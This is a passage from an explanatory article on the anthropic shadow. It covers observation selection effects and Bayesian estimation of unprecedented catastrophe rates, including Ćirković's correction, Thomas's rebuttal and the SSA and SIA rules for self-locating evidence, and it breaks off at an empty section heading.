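# The anthropic shadow and how to estimate catastrophe risks that have no precedent

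## What it means to estimate a catastrophe nobody could have recorded

The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that we could not have observed because they would have prevented our existence. The term also refers to a bias that some argue these catastrophes cause. Observers can only look back on histories in which they survived, so the past may make deadly events look rarer than they are. Philosophers, physicists and risk analysts disagree about whether this bias is real, which matters for estimating the probability that an event nobody has ever seen will end humanity or all life on Earth.

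Fears that collisions in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State, might destroy the planet led physicists to write a detailed technical report. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) lists the scenarios they examined: a change in the state of empty space, a black hole that consumes the Earth, and a stable "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. The physicists could not consult a record of how often such events had happened on Earth, because a single one would have left nobody to read it. An AI system trusted to approve experiments would face the same problem, and a mistake in how it interpreted our survival so far would affect its approvals.

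### Rates, priors and likelihoods

Estimating the risk of a catastrophe means estimating its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens. If the rate is a constant μ, the chance of going a time t without the event is e^(−μt). At a rate of one in a million per year, a planet has a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand years, a 37% chance of lasting a million, and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten million. A long record without the event would therefore be very unlikely if the rate were high, which is why people ordinarily find such a record reassuring.

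Coin flips show how to use a record of past events to estimate an unknown rate. Suppose a drawer holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads one time in ten, the other half the time. Someone takes a coin out without looking, flips it four times and gets four tails. Before the flips, each coin had a probability of 1/2 of being the one chosen, which is called the prior. The likelihood is how probable the evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. Here it is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, for the coin that seldom lands heads, and 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, for the fair one. To apply Bayes' theorem, one multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the two products so that they add up to one. The probability that the chosen coin is the one that seldom lands heads is then 0.91.

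This step is Bayesian updating. The evidence affects the result only through the ratio of the likelihoods, which here is about 10.5 to 1. If the drawer had held nine fair coins for every biased one, the same four tails would have raised the probability of a biased coin from 0.10 to only 0.54. So two analysts can agree completely about what the evidence favours and still reach different answers if they started with different probabilities.

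The prior matters less as the number of flips grows. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, considers a coin whose chance of heads, P, could be anything from 0 to 1. If n flips give heads with frequency f, the likelihood of a candidate value p is proportional to p^(fn) × (1 − p)^(n − fn). The likelihood peaks at p = f, and the peak narrows as n grows. If f = 0.4 after 20 flips, the result is about two-thirds as probable with a fair coin as with a coin for which P = 0.4, so it is only weak evidence against the fair coin. After 400 flips with the same frequency, the result is about 3,000 times more probable if P = 0.4 than if the coin is fair. By then, anyone whose prior did not rule out values near 0.4 should be confident that P is close to the observed frequency.

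Estimating a hazard rate from a geological record works in roughly the same way, with each century as a flip and a very large eruption as heads. But the calculation assumes that every flip was recorded, whatever the result.

### The planes that came back

Records sometimes have gaps that depend on what the missing entries would have contained. The standard illustration comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald worked on aircraft vulnerability with the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. According to Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), the military was inclined to armour the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes. Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits in combat fell evenly over the aircraft, so a part with few holes on the returning planes was one where a hit tended to bring the plane down.

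In an invented example, 200 planes take one hit each, 100 in the engine and 100 in an equal area of fuselage. Sixty of the planes hit in the engine crash, as do five of those hit in the fuselage. The ground crew then counts 40 engine holes and 95 fuselage holes, and a commander who goes by the count will armour the fuselage. Wald's premise was that hits were evenly spread to begin with. If so, the shortage of engine holes measures how deadly engine hits are, and the armour should go on the engine. Without that premise, the shortage could also mean that enemy gunners hit the fuselage more often. The correction therefore requires some knowledge, from outside the sample, of what the full set would have looked like.

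(The popular version of the story, with Wald surprising the generals, deserves some caution. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, finds a solid germ of truth in it but very little evidence for its best parts. The statistical work itself is on paper, in the memoranda reprinted as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.)

A selection effect of this kind changes the likelihoods. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, illustrates this with a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats, which seem equally plausible. The farmer sets a trap and first catches a mouse. This would support the mouse theory if the trap could also hold a rat, but it is an ordinary mousetrap and cannot. Unless mice are very scarce, the first catch will be a mouse on either theory, so the likelihoods are nearly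 equal, their ratio is about 1, and the odds barely change. Carter's rule is to calculate each likelihood assuming that the conditions for getting the data at all have been met.

He then applies the rule about the trap to the farmer too. Data can be collected only if someone exists to collect it. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) calls the biases that arise from this precondition "observation selection effects".

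Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but this may be weak evidence that events able to wipe it out are very rare, because anyone considering the evidence must live on a planet that has survived so far, however often planets perish. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that our survival does not even seem to rule out that the average cosmic neighbourhood is sterilized every 10,000 years or so, with Earth an extraordinarily lucky exception. If that were true, our prospects for the next 10,000 years would be poor.

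### What kind of record a hazard could leave

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) sorts threats to humanity by cause into natural, human-made and intermediate ones. Intermediate threats, such as new diseases, depend on how people and their environment interact. For estimating a rate, the cause matters less than the evidence an earlier case would have left. A nearby supernova and vacuum decay are both natural, for example, but only the supernova could have left evidence for us to find.

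Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions recur and leave traces. Impacts leave craters and shocked glass, eruptions leave calderas and layers of ash, and a nearby supernova could leave chemical anomalies in ice cores. An analyst can estimate how often such events happen by counting their traces and dividing by the time they span. Erosion distorts the count by removing old craters, and the anthropic shadow may distort it too. When Ćirković and colleagues plot the known craters by size and age, the corner for large, recent impacts is empty apart from Chicxulub, the crater that dates from the end of the dinosaurs. They offer this as a possible illustration of the shadow, because if a 100-kilometre body had struck within the last million years, nobody would be alive to find its crater. But large impacts are rare enough that the corner would be empty anyway, so the plot alone cannot show whether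 the shadow is responsible. Their example of a near miss is the eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago, which conceivably cut the human population to about 1,000. A somewhat worse eruption would have left no humans to study it.

Vacuum decay leaves no past events for us to count. Physicists use "vacuum" for the lowest available state of empty space, and ours may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If some region dropped to a lower state, the change would spread at practically the speed of light and destroy whatever it met. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that we could see a slower front of destruction as a dark sphere in the sky before it reached us, but we would learn of vacuum decay only at the instant it arrived. Every observer will therefore see a clear sky and an intact Earth, whether the true rate is high or low.

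Dangers created by new technology have no long record. Engineered microorganisms, nuclear war and artificial intelligence did not exist in the Cretaceous, so the survival of life through that period has no direct bearing on them. Tegmark and Bostrom limit their estimate to exogenous catastrophes, those whose rate does not depend on human activity, and state that it does not in general cover disasters that become possible only after some invention. Physics experiments may be an exception. A collider is a new machine, but cosmic rays have produced violent collisions throughout the history of the universe. If collisions like the collider's have already happened many times in nature, they provide a long record for judging the danger.

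### Events that might kill everyone and events that would

An omnicidal event permanently ends all observers, and a potentially omnicidal event has some probability of doing so, which Thomas sets at 10% to have a definite figure. Researchers write P for the chance of the catastrophe per period and Q for the chance that observers survive a catastrophe, so an omnicidal event has Q = 0 and Thomas's example has Q = 0.9.

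The probability Q of surviving a catastrophe affects how many past events survivors can find in the record. With Q = 0.9, a planet has a 35% chance of surviving ten such events, and its inhabitants might well find evidence of all ten. With Q = 0.1, the chance of surviving even five is one in 100,000. With Q = 0, as for vacuum decay, the observed frequency f is zero for every observer. Toba-sized eruptions fall somewhere in between, where f can be a real count and the open question is whether to raise it. The 2010 model is an attempt to answer that question with a formula in P and Q.

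The words "permanently" and "all observers" both matter in the definition. Ćirković and colleagues mention the suggestion, perhaps half joking, that some dinosaur species might have evolved intelligence. If one had, the Chicxulub impact would have killed every observer then alive, and the planet would probably still have been unfit for new ones two million years later. But the impact did not prevent humans from evolving. An analyst must therefore specify whose end the estimate concerns, because life has survived for nearly four billion years and *Homo sapiens* for only about 200,000. If a type of eruption would kill every human but leave some other life alive, only the shorter record can provide evidence of how often it would cause human extinction.

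### Where the idea came from

The reasoning began in cosmology. Several physicists had noticed that large numbers built from different physical quantities, such as the strength of gravity and the age of the universe, roughly coincide. Paul Dirac thought the coincidence called for new physics in which gravity weakens over time. Robert Dicke replied in 1961 that observers like us need both heavy elements, which earlier stars had to make, and stars that are still burning, so we were bound to find the universe at about the age of a typical star. Carter's *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, presented at a symposium in 1973 and published the next year, turned Dicke's point into a general rule that the conditions necessary for our presence as observers restrict what we can expect to observe. The "weak" form of the rule concerns our place in space and time. A "strong"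 form, about the constants of nature, is more contentious, and Carter himself held it with less conviction.

Estimates of catastrophe rates need only the weak form. Carter's 1983 paper uses it to argue that we can't infer from life on Earth whether life is common on habitable planets, because the first planet we could inspect had to have life on it. The worry about extinction comes from replacing "life arose here" with "nothing has destroyed life here" in this argument.

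The philosopher John Leslie applied anthropic reasoning to human extinction in *The End of the World* (1996). He is one of the two namesakes of what Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, calls the Carter-Leslie Doomsday Argument. The argument treats one's own place in the order of human births as evidence that there will not be vastly more births to come. It does not depend on catastrophes missing from the record. Bostrom then attempted a general theory of observation selection effects, including rules for reasoning about one's own place among observers. The choice between such rules also affects estimates of risk.

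The idea was soon applied to catastrophe rates. Tegmark and Bostrom published their application in 2005, and *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a reply from the same month, claimed that they had made a fundamental error. The extended version of their paper thanks three physicists for "spotting loopholes" in an earlier draft. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) worked out a toy model for a single very destructive event, such as a Toba-scale eruption. He observed that although we can expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow, we cannot expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday. Three years later he, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom extended the model to a series of disasters and named the effect the anthropic shadow. They wanted risk analysts to routinely correct historical frequencies for it. Thomas argues that no such correction is needed,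 because what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, and the fact that a record of our own extinction could never have reached us makes no difference by itself.

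## Whether an observed frequency should be corrected for our survival

Suppose a geologist has estimated the rate of very large eruptions by counting ash layers. Ćirković and colleagues would raise the estimate by a factor that depends on how deadly the eruptions are, while Thomas would leave it unchanged. For events that hardly anyone would survive, the two estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

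### The toy model and the factor of 5.5

Ćirković first worked out the correction in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. He was arguing against the "rare Earth" hypothesis, which holds that complex life needs an unlikely combination of conditions, including a rate of catastrophes low enough for life to continue but high enough to clear space for new species. He wanted to show that we cannot infer from Earth's past whether its rate is unusual. He used a simple model in which a single catastrophe either happens or does not during some period.

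The model has three outcomes. With probability 1 − P there is no catastrophe, and observers exist at the end. With probability PQ the catastrophe happens and observers exist anyway. With probability P(1 − Q) it happens and there are no observers. Anyone who looks back must be in one of the outcomes that contain observers, and these have a total probability of 1 − P + PQ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a catastrophe lies in our past, given that we exist, is therefore

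PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

PQ / [1 − P(1 − Q)] is never more than P. The denominator is smallest when P = 1, where it equals Q, so dividing PQ by it gives at most P.

Ćirković considers an eruption on the scale of Toba that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years (P = 0.5) and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving (Q = 0.1). Out of 1,000 planets with these odds, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and the inhabitants survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The real chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković calls this ratio the overconfidence parameter, and in general it equals (1 − P + PQ)/Q.

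For rare events the ratio is close to 1/Q. If observers survive 90% of the time, as in Thomas's standard example, the ratio is at most about 1.11, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a geological estimate. It can approach 10 if they survive 10% of the time, and 100 if they survive 1% of the time. As Q approaches 0, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity.

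The formula assumes that catastrophes only reduce the chance that observers appear. But Ćirković himself points out that if the Chicxulub impact had been much smaller, the dinosaurs might have lived on and humans might never have evolved. Observers whose evolution depended on mass extinctions would find them in their past even if such events were rarer on most planets, so selection could make catastrophes look more common than they are. Even if we should correct for survival, then, we need some biology to know whether to raise or lower the observed frequency.

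### From one disaster to a series

The 2010 paper extends the model to N possible disasters. Ćirković and colleagues write α for the chance that each one happens and β for the chance that it is lethal, so α corresponds to P and 1 − β to Q. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is

C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k disasters in N slots. Starting from the assumption that all combinations of α and β are equally probable, they use Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each combination is after k disasters. If k = 0, the record contains no information about how lethal the disasters are. As k rises, high values of β become less probable, because a long series of very lethal disasters would have left nobody to count them.

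The same formula also undercuts the case for a correction. It depends on α only through α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k), which is the same as the likelihood for a coin and so peaks at the observed frequency, k/N. In one case the paper plots, with four slots and two disasters, the most probable value of α is 1/2, just as it would be if the disasters were harmless. So the paper's series model gives no upward correction when α is unknown and one updates on the whole record. The factor of 5.5 applies instead to the number of disasters survivors will find in their past if the rate is already known.

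*Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* describes a plan to study the bias further by simulating many worlds for each pair of values of α and β, with the expectation that survivors' records would be strongly biased. One participant in an online discussion of the paper argued that if P, the chance of an event in each period, is unknown, the simulation should draw it from the prior instead of holding it fixed. Suppose that P is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and that each event has a 10% chance of ending life. Observers in the high-rate worlds will tend to underestimate the danger, but there will be few of them. After 50 periods, there would be about 68 inhabited low-rate worlds for every inhabited high-rate one, so nearly everyone who trusts a quiet record would be right to do so.

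### Craters and eruptions

Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to lower estimates for hazards that meet three conditions: they could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, their rates are quite uncertain, and the estimates rest mainly on traces found on Earth. Their list includes impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and extremely strong solar flares. They would correct for this bias in addition to any correction for erosion.

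If a geologist fits a curve to the sizes and ages of known impact craters and extends it to bodies 100 kilometres across, the paper predicts that the result will be too low. It acknowledges that telescope searches for asteroids now matter more than craters for estimating the danger. The crater record would still matter if the searches had missed a population of large, dark bodies.

For eruptions, the paper cites evidence that supervolcanism may have caused the end-Permian mass extinction about 251 million years ago, which killed up to 96% of non-bacterial species. Together with Toba, this suggests that eruptions can be deadly enough for a correction to matter. But the paper gives no corrected rate for eruptions or impacts, and it states that accurate corrections would need more realistic models. The figure of 5.5 comes from illustrative values of P and Q. Nobody has measured the chance that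 humans survive a Toba-scale eruption, and surviving one is not enough evidence to set that chance at 10%.

The crater data also give the idea little support. In the same online discussion, one participant replotted the craters from the database the paper had used. The first plots contained data-conversion errors and used a logarithmic time axis, which another participant showed would create a downward slope even if impacts were random. The corrected plot showed an impact in the corner for large, recent craters, which is supposed to be empty. The participant who made it saw only a faint sign of a shadow, mostly due to the three biggest craters since Chicxulub. This was an informal check, but even a clear gap would not settle the dispute, because Thomas also expects survivors to find few recent giant craters. He disagrees about what they should infer from the ones they do find.

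### Survival as evidence of a low rate

Thomas agrees that if we take our survival for granted, the observed frequency suggests a higher true rate. But our survival is also evidence that the rate is low. He argues that these two effects cancel, so the full record supports a rate close to the observed frequency.

Thomas uses a case he calls Supervolcano. There is one Earthling in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and each eruption has a chance Q of sparing life on Earth. Jack, the nth Earthling, where n is large, knows Q but not P. He checks the geological record and finds that eruptions have happened with frequency f and none ended life on Earth. Thomas argues that Jack should become confident that P is close to f, for the same reason that someone who has flipped a coin many times should trust the observed frequency of heads.

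Suppose, using values from the toy model, that Q = 0.1 and that there has been one eruption in 11 periods, which life survived. The two hypotheses are P = 1/2 and P = 1/11. The observed frequency is 1/11, so the record appears to favour P = 1/11. A 5.5-fold upward correction would give P = 1/2.

An eruption is fatal nine times out of ten, so the chance of surviving one period is 1 − 0.9P. This is 0.55 if P = 1/2 and about 0.918 if P = 1/11. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.55¹¹, or about 0.0014, at the higher rate and 0.918¹¹, or about 0.39, at the lower rate. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.

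Given that we survived, the toy model's formula gives a 1/11 chance of finding an eruption in any particular period if P = 1/2, and a 1/101 chance if P = 1/11. The chance of finding exactly one eruption in 11 periods is then 0.386 or 0.099, respectively. Finding exactly one therefore favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1, since survivors at the lower rate would usually have found none.

Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72, so the complete evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. It may be easier to see this by counting planets:

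| | P = 1/2 | P = 1/11 | Odds for the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Inhabited after 11 periods | 1,393 | 391,035 | 281 to 1 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption | 537 | 38,554 | 72 to 1 |

Inhabited planets with the higher rate are more likely than those with the lower rate to have exactly one eruption on record, 39% against 10%. But they are so rare that about 98.6% of the planets in the last row have the lower rate. The upward correction arises when someone leaves out survival and so treats the 1,393 inhabited planets with the higher rate and the 391,035 with the lower rate as equally numerous. That person sees only the 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher rate and ends up about 80% confident that P = 1/2.

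The value of Q doesn't affect the final odds, because the chance of surviving the one eruption that happened is 0.1 on either hypothesis and so cancels. The remaining comparison is between a coin that lands heads half the time and one that lands heads one time in 11. Getting one head in 11 flips also gives odds of 72 to 1.

A longer record does not justify the correction. With 110 periods and ten eruptions, each set of odds is raised to the tenth power. Someone who took survival for granted would favour the higher rate by more than 800,000 to 1, but survival itself would favour the lower rate by about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1.

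### Base-rate neglect

Thomas argues that the upward correction is a form of base-rate neglect, which means judging by new evidence while ignoring how probable the hypotheses already were. He illustrates this with a medical test. Suppose fewer than 1% of people with a disease test negative, and Jones tests negative. This is strong evidence that she is healthy, but she may still be ill if she was very likely to have the disease beforehand. If 999 out of 1,000 patients like her have it, and 1% of the ill patients test negative and all healthy patients do, then about ten ill patients test negative for every healthy one, so Jones is probably ill. In the eruption case, Jack's survival makes a low rate very probable before he looks at the frequency.

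The factor of 5.5 also depends on the direction of the inference. If Jack knows that P is 1/2, he should expect a past frequency of about 1/11, because people are more likely to survive histories with few eruptions. But finding a frequency of 1/11 does not mean he should expect P to be 1/2, because he would also expect that frequency if P were 1/11 and eruptions were harmless. He has to weigh the possibilities against each other.

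Thomas finds it unclear what the 2010 paper means when it says that the actual probability is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". In the single-event model, the inhabitants of each planet find either one eruption or none. The figure of 1/11 is the average over all planets with survivors, so nobody would get it as an estimate from their own planet's record. The model describes how survivors' records are distributed when P is known, but it doesn't include an analyst who starts out ignorant of P and learns from a record. Advice about estimation requires adding that analyst, and the correction disappears if the analyst uses all the evidence.

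Thomas makes a similar complaint about published bounds on the rates of human extinction and vacuum decay, which also treat part of the evidence from survival as background.

### Dogs, Martians and green skies

The coin may seem a poor comparison, since no result of a flip prevents the flipper from existing. Thomas therefore goes from the coin to Jack in steps, asking at each step whether anything has changed that could affect the estimate of P.

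In the Barking Dog thought experiment, Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias n times. Each time his dog Gemma sees heads, she barks with probability 1 − Q. In this case, she never barks. Heads represents an eruption, and a bark means the eruption was fatal. If there were k heads, the probability that Gemma stayed quiet throughout is Q^k, whatever the coin's bias. So once Jacob has counted the heads, her silence gives him no further evidence about the bias, and he should estimate it in the ordinary way.

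In The Martians, a parallel series of generations lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill, the nth Martian, lives at the same time as Jack. She learns from Earth's history that eruptions have happened with frequency f and that none was fatal. Unlike a bark, a fatal eruption would have changed how many people ever live. Some theories of self-locating evidence make this relevant to P, but Thomas thinks that our ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on it. If he is right, Jill should conclude that P is close to f.

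Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so she, unlike Jack, could have found that a volcano had killed everyone there. If the anthropic shadow distorts Jack's estimate, it ought to differ from hers. But Thomas points out that they can share nearly all their evidence. Both can know the complete history of eruptions, the value of Q, and that there is a Jack on Earth and a Jill on Mars. They differ only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Whatever the value of P, their shared evidence leaves open both being Jack and being Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why either should be more likely at a high eruption rate than at a low one. So Jack and Jill should agree about P.

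Thomas denies that Jack, unlike Jill, can know without looking that no eruption was fatal. Jack wouldn't be there if one had been, but he can't infer from his existence alone that none was. Before he learns anything about his situation, he might be a Martian for all he knows. He has to learn that he is an Earthling and that n generations have gone by on Earth, and Jill can learn the same things about him.

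Toby Crisford made a similar argument in 2022, two years before Thomas's paper. He imagines a planet whose sky is still blue, where catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. On average, planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than other planets with the same underlying rate, which by itself would suggest that the inhabitants' record makes catastrophes look too rare. A sky that is still blue is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two considerations cancel exactly. The inhabitants can therefore estimate the rate from the number of past catastrophes without considering the colour of the sky. An upward correction on Earth would require a reason to treat extinction differently from a green sky.

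Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, likewise argues that reasoning about selection effects applies to any entity whose selection is uncertain, not just observers. That supports comparisons with dogs and skies, but it doesn't by itself show which comparison fits our situation. Nobody seems to have published a defence of the upward correction against Thomas's argument in 2025 or 2026.

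### "We could not have observed anything else"

Much of the intuitive appeal of the anthropic shadow comes from examples in which someone could not have got a different result. Thomas discusses a version of a fishing example from Bostrom's book. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch tells her little about how many small fish there are, because they would have slipped through. Similarly, if every eruption is fatal, Jack could not have found one in his past, so a past without eruptions seems to tell him little about how common they are.

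Thomas then supposes that someone carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. The large holes are now good evidence that there are no small fish, since otherwise the designer would have made the holes smaller. Sarah still could not have caught a small fish, but she can now be confident that there are none. How much she learns therefore depends on what she can infer from having this particular net, as well as on whether she could have got a different result.

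Jack has to ask the same thing about the existence of an nth Earthling. Suppose that every eruption is fatal, so Q = 0. If there have been 11 generations, there were certainly no eruptions, and checking the rocks adds nothing. But the chance that there would be 11 generations is one in 2,048 if P = 1/2, and about 90% if P = 1/100. A long history therefore supports a low rate by its length alone, even in the case where Ćirković and colleagues say that history should give us no confidence.

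Survivorship bias depends on how the sample was chosen. In another of Thomas's examples, David finds ten people over 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but he learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he went looking for people who had lived that long. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence that the diet was healthy. The two groups could look exactly alike, but most of the people he picked at random might have died young.

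A defender of the correction can reply that Jack, unlike David in the second version, could never have picked a planet in advance and then discovered that everyone on it had died. On this view, Jack can use only likelihoods that are conditional on his existence, because his existence could never count as a surprise. He should therefore use the 3.9 to 1 from the worked example and ignore the 281 to 1.

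Crisford uses a thought experiment with two guns to test whether your own survival is evidence about the risk you faced. One gun fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. Now you have to play again with either gun. If your survival were no evidence about which gun you held, you would have no reason to prefer either. But you have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds if you plan to keep the same gun, and about a one in 1,000 chance if you plan to switch. Anyone planning in advance would choose to keep the gun. It would be odd to abandon that plan after the first round on the grounds that you couldn't have observed your own death.

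This shows that survival has to count as evidence if probabilities are to guide future decisions, which is why we estimate catastrophe rates at all. A defender of the correction could reply that the example is about good policies and leaves open what the survivor should believe. But then the corrected probability would be a bad guide to choosing a gun, and it is hard to see why it would be a better guide to how much to spend on protection against volcanoes. It also seems inconsistent to treat our survival as certain when we look back but uncertain when we look ahead.

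### What remains of the 2010 argument

The toy model's formula is correct, and so is its main implication that surviving histories contain fewer catastrophes than average. If P = 1/2 and Q = 0.1, survivors will find one eruption in 11 periods on average, although the underlying chance would produce 5.5. This matters when someone already knows the rate from another source. If astronomers had firmly established the rate of large impacts by counting asteroids, and the crater record showed fewer, they would not have to conclude that they had miscounted. Some of the difference could be due to our survival, provided that observers would rarely survive the kind of impact that was missing.

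The cancellation does not depend on the details of the toy model. Even if recent disasters are rarer in the record than old ones, because a planet needs time to become fit for observers again, the likelihood is still a product of two factors: the chance that a given series of disasters happens, which depends on the underlying rate, and the chance that observers exist after that series, which depends on biology. If the record is complete and the biology doesn't depend on the rate, the second factor is the same for every candidate rate and cancels when the rates are compared.

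The chance of survival no longer drops out of the calculation if our estimate of how deadly an event is depends on our estimate of how common it is. Suppose there have been two eruptions in ten periods, neither of them fatal, and geologists are considering two theories. In the first, the chance of an eruption in each period is P = 0.2 and observers survive half of all eruptions. In the second, P = 0.3 and they survive 90%. The number of eruptions slightly favours the lower rate, by about 1.3 to 1. But the chance of surviving both eruptions is 0.25 on the first theory and 0.81 on the second, so the complete evidence favours the higher rate by about 2.5 to 1. Knowing that we survived therefore raises the estimate, but not because of an anthropic shadow, since Jill on Mars would draw the same conclusion.

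A short record can also justify an estimate above the observed frequency. Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times should conclude that the chance of heads is close to zero, though probably not exactly zero. With fewer flips there is more room for error. If all values of P are equally probable at the start and there are no eruptions in four periods, the average estimate of P afterwards is 1/6, even though the observed frequency is zero. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that the number of possible disasters has to be small for events on the scale of extinction, so records will often be short in practice. The prior then strongly influences the result, and an analyst who wants to be cautious about eruptions should build that caution into the prior instead of multiplying the count by 5.5.

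Ćirković's original point about other planets holds up better than the advice to risk analysts. Suppose half of all habitable planets have the higher eruption rate from the worked example and half have the lower one. After 11 periods, about 281 out of 282 inhabited planets will have the lower rate. Their inhabitants will be right to think their own planet is fairly safe, but badly wrong if they assume habitable planets in general are equally safe.

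## How theories of self-location change the answer

Thomas's case against the upward correction depends on a claim about self-locating evidence, which is information about who, where or when one is. He argues that once Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars share everything else they know, knowing "I am Jack" gives Jack no further evidence about the eruption rate. Philosophers have proposed several rules for weighing self-locating evidence, and these give different answers even in simple cases. A defender of the anthropic shadow could hope that one of them justifies the correction.

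### Two rules for reasoning about who you are

Suppose someone flips a fair coin in a hotel. If it lands heads, one guest wakes up in Room 1. If it lands tails, ten guests wake up, one in each of Rooms 1 to 10. You are a guest who has just woken up. You know all this, but you haven't seen your room number.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you had been picked at random from a set of observers in the actual world, called your reference class. Here the reference class is the guests. Somebody wakes up however the coin lands, so on waking you should still give heads a probability of 1/2. Then you see that you are in Room 1. This was certain after heads but had a one in ten chance after tails, so the probability of heads rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

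Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your own existence is evidence for worlds that contain more observers. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) defines SIA as the claim that Alice's existence supports the hypotheses that make her existence more likely. Tails produces ten times as many guests, so on waking you should favour tails by 10 to 1. Seeing that you are in Room 1 favours heads by 10 to 1, which returns your probability of heads to 1/2.

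*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* explains that the sampling in both rules is a metaphor, so neither requires a lottery that assigned minds to bodies. It is enough that, before you know what your memories contain, they could be any of the sets of memories that exist in the universe.

To use SSA, you also have to decide who belongs in the reference class. Suppose the hotel has 90 staff, who are awake whichever way the coin lands. If they count, there are 91 observers after heads and 100 after tails, so your chance of being the guest in Room 1 is 1/91 or 1/100. The probability of heads is then 52% instead of 91%. Under SIA it is 50% with or without the staff. The details of the hotel don't settle whether to count the staff, and supporters of SSA have no agreed way to decide.

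### How SSA can raise a risk estimate

The doomsday argument applies SSA to the whole human species. Suppose there will be either 150 billion humans in total or 150 trillion, and that everything we know about wars, diseases and asteroids gives the smaller total a probability of 10%. You know your approximate place in the order of births, which is somewhere in the first 150 billion. If you were picked at random from all the humans who will ever live, you were 1,000 times more likely to get that place under the smaller total. The odds for the smaller total therefore rise from 1:9 to 1,000:9, and the probability of early extinction from 10% to 99%.

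An analyst who accepted the doomsday argument would raise every estimate of extinction risk. The argument does not depend on missing catastrophes, and would work equally well if we could see every past one. It fails under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives the larger total population a 1,000 to 1 advantage because it contains more people. This advantage cancels the evidence from your birth order, so the probability of early extinction stays at 10%.

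Both rules have consequences that most people find hard to accept. Imagine that the first two humans will have billions of descendants if a fair coin lands tails, and none if it lands heads. Under SSA they should be almost certain of heads before they flip it, since tails would make them extraordinarily early among all humans. SIA avoids this result, but suppose physicists can't decide between two theories of the universe, and one implies a trillion times as many people in our situation. Under SIA we should favour that theory by a trillion to one before anyone has done the experiment that could settle the matter.

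### A cold war under both rules

People sometimes use the anthropic shadow to argue that surviving the Cold War is no evidence that the danger was small, since we would have had to survive it in order to ask. In 2023 Jessica Taylor tested this argument under SSA and SIA. Her model has a single inhabited planet with either a high or a low latent risk, meaning the chance of extinction if a cold war happens. The high risk is 99% and the low risk is 10%. A cold war happens or doesn't, and all four combinations are equally likely. One billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless humanity has gone extinct. (The model leaves out people who live during the war.)

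Before you know when you live, SSA gives each history a probability equal to its chance of happening. SIA multiplies that chance by the history's population, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1.

| History | People | SSA, before you know when you live | SIA, before you know when you live |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, cold war, extinction | 1 billion | 24.75% | 14.3% |
| High risk, cold war, survival | 2 billion | 0.25% | 0.29% |
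| Low risk, cold war, extinction | 1 billion | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Low risk, cold war, survival | 2 billion | 22.5% | 26.0% |
| High risk, no cold war | 2 billion | 25% | 28.9% |
| Low risk, no cold war | 2 billion | 25% | 28.9% |

The high-risk rows add up to 50% under SSA and 43.6% under SIA. SIA gives the lower figure because high-risk planets tend to have fewer people.

Now you learn that you live after a cold war, which leaves only the second and fourth rows. In both, half of all people live after the war, so being one of them doesn't favour either row. The odds of low risk to high risk are therefore 22.5 to 0.25 under SSA and 26.0 to 0.29 under SIA. Before rounding, both ratios are exactly 90 to 1, so the probability of high risk falls to 1.1%. The anthropic shadow argument would be right only if that probability had stayed the same.

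The agreement between SSA and SIA doesn't depend on the exact figures. Under Taylor's general condition, they disagree only when the worlds that are still possible have different populations. In her model, all of those worlds have two billion people once you know that humanity survived the war.

### When the populations differ

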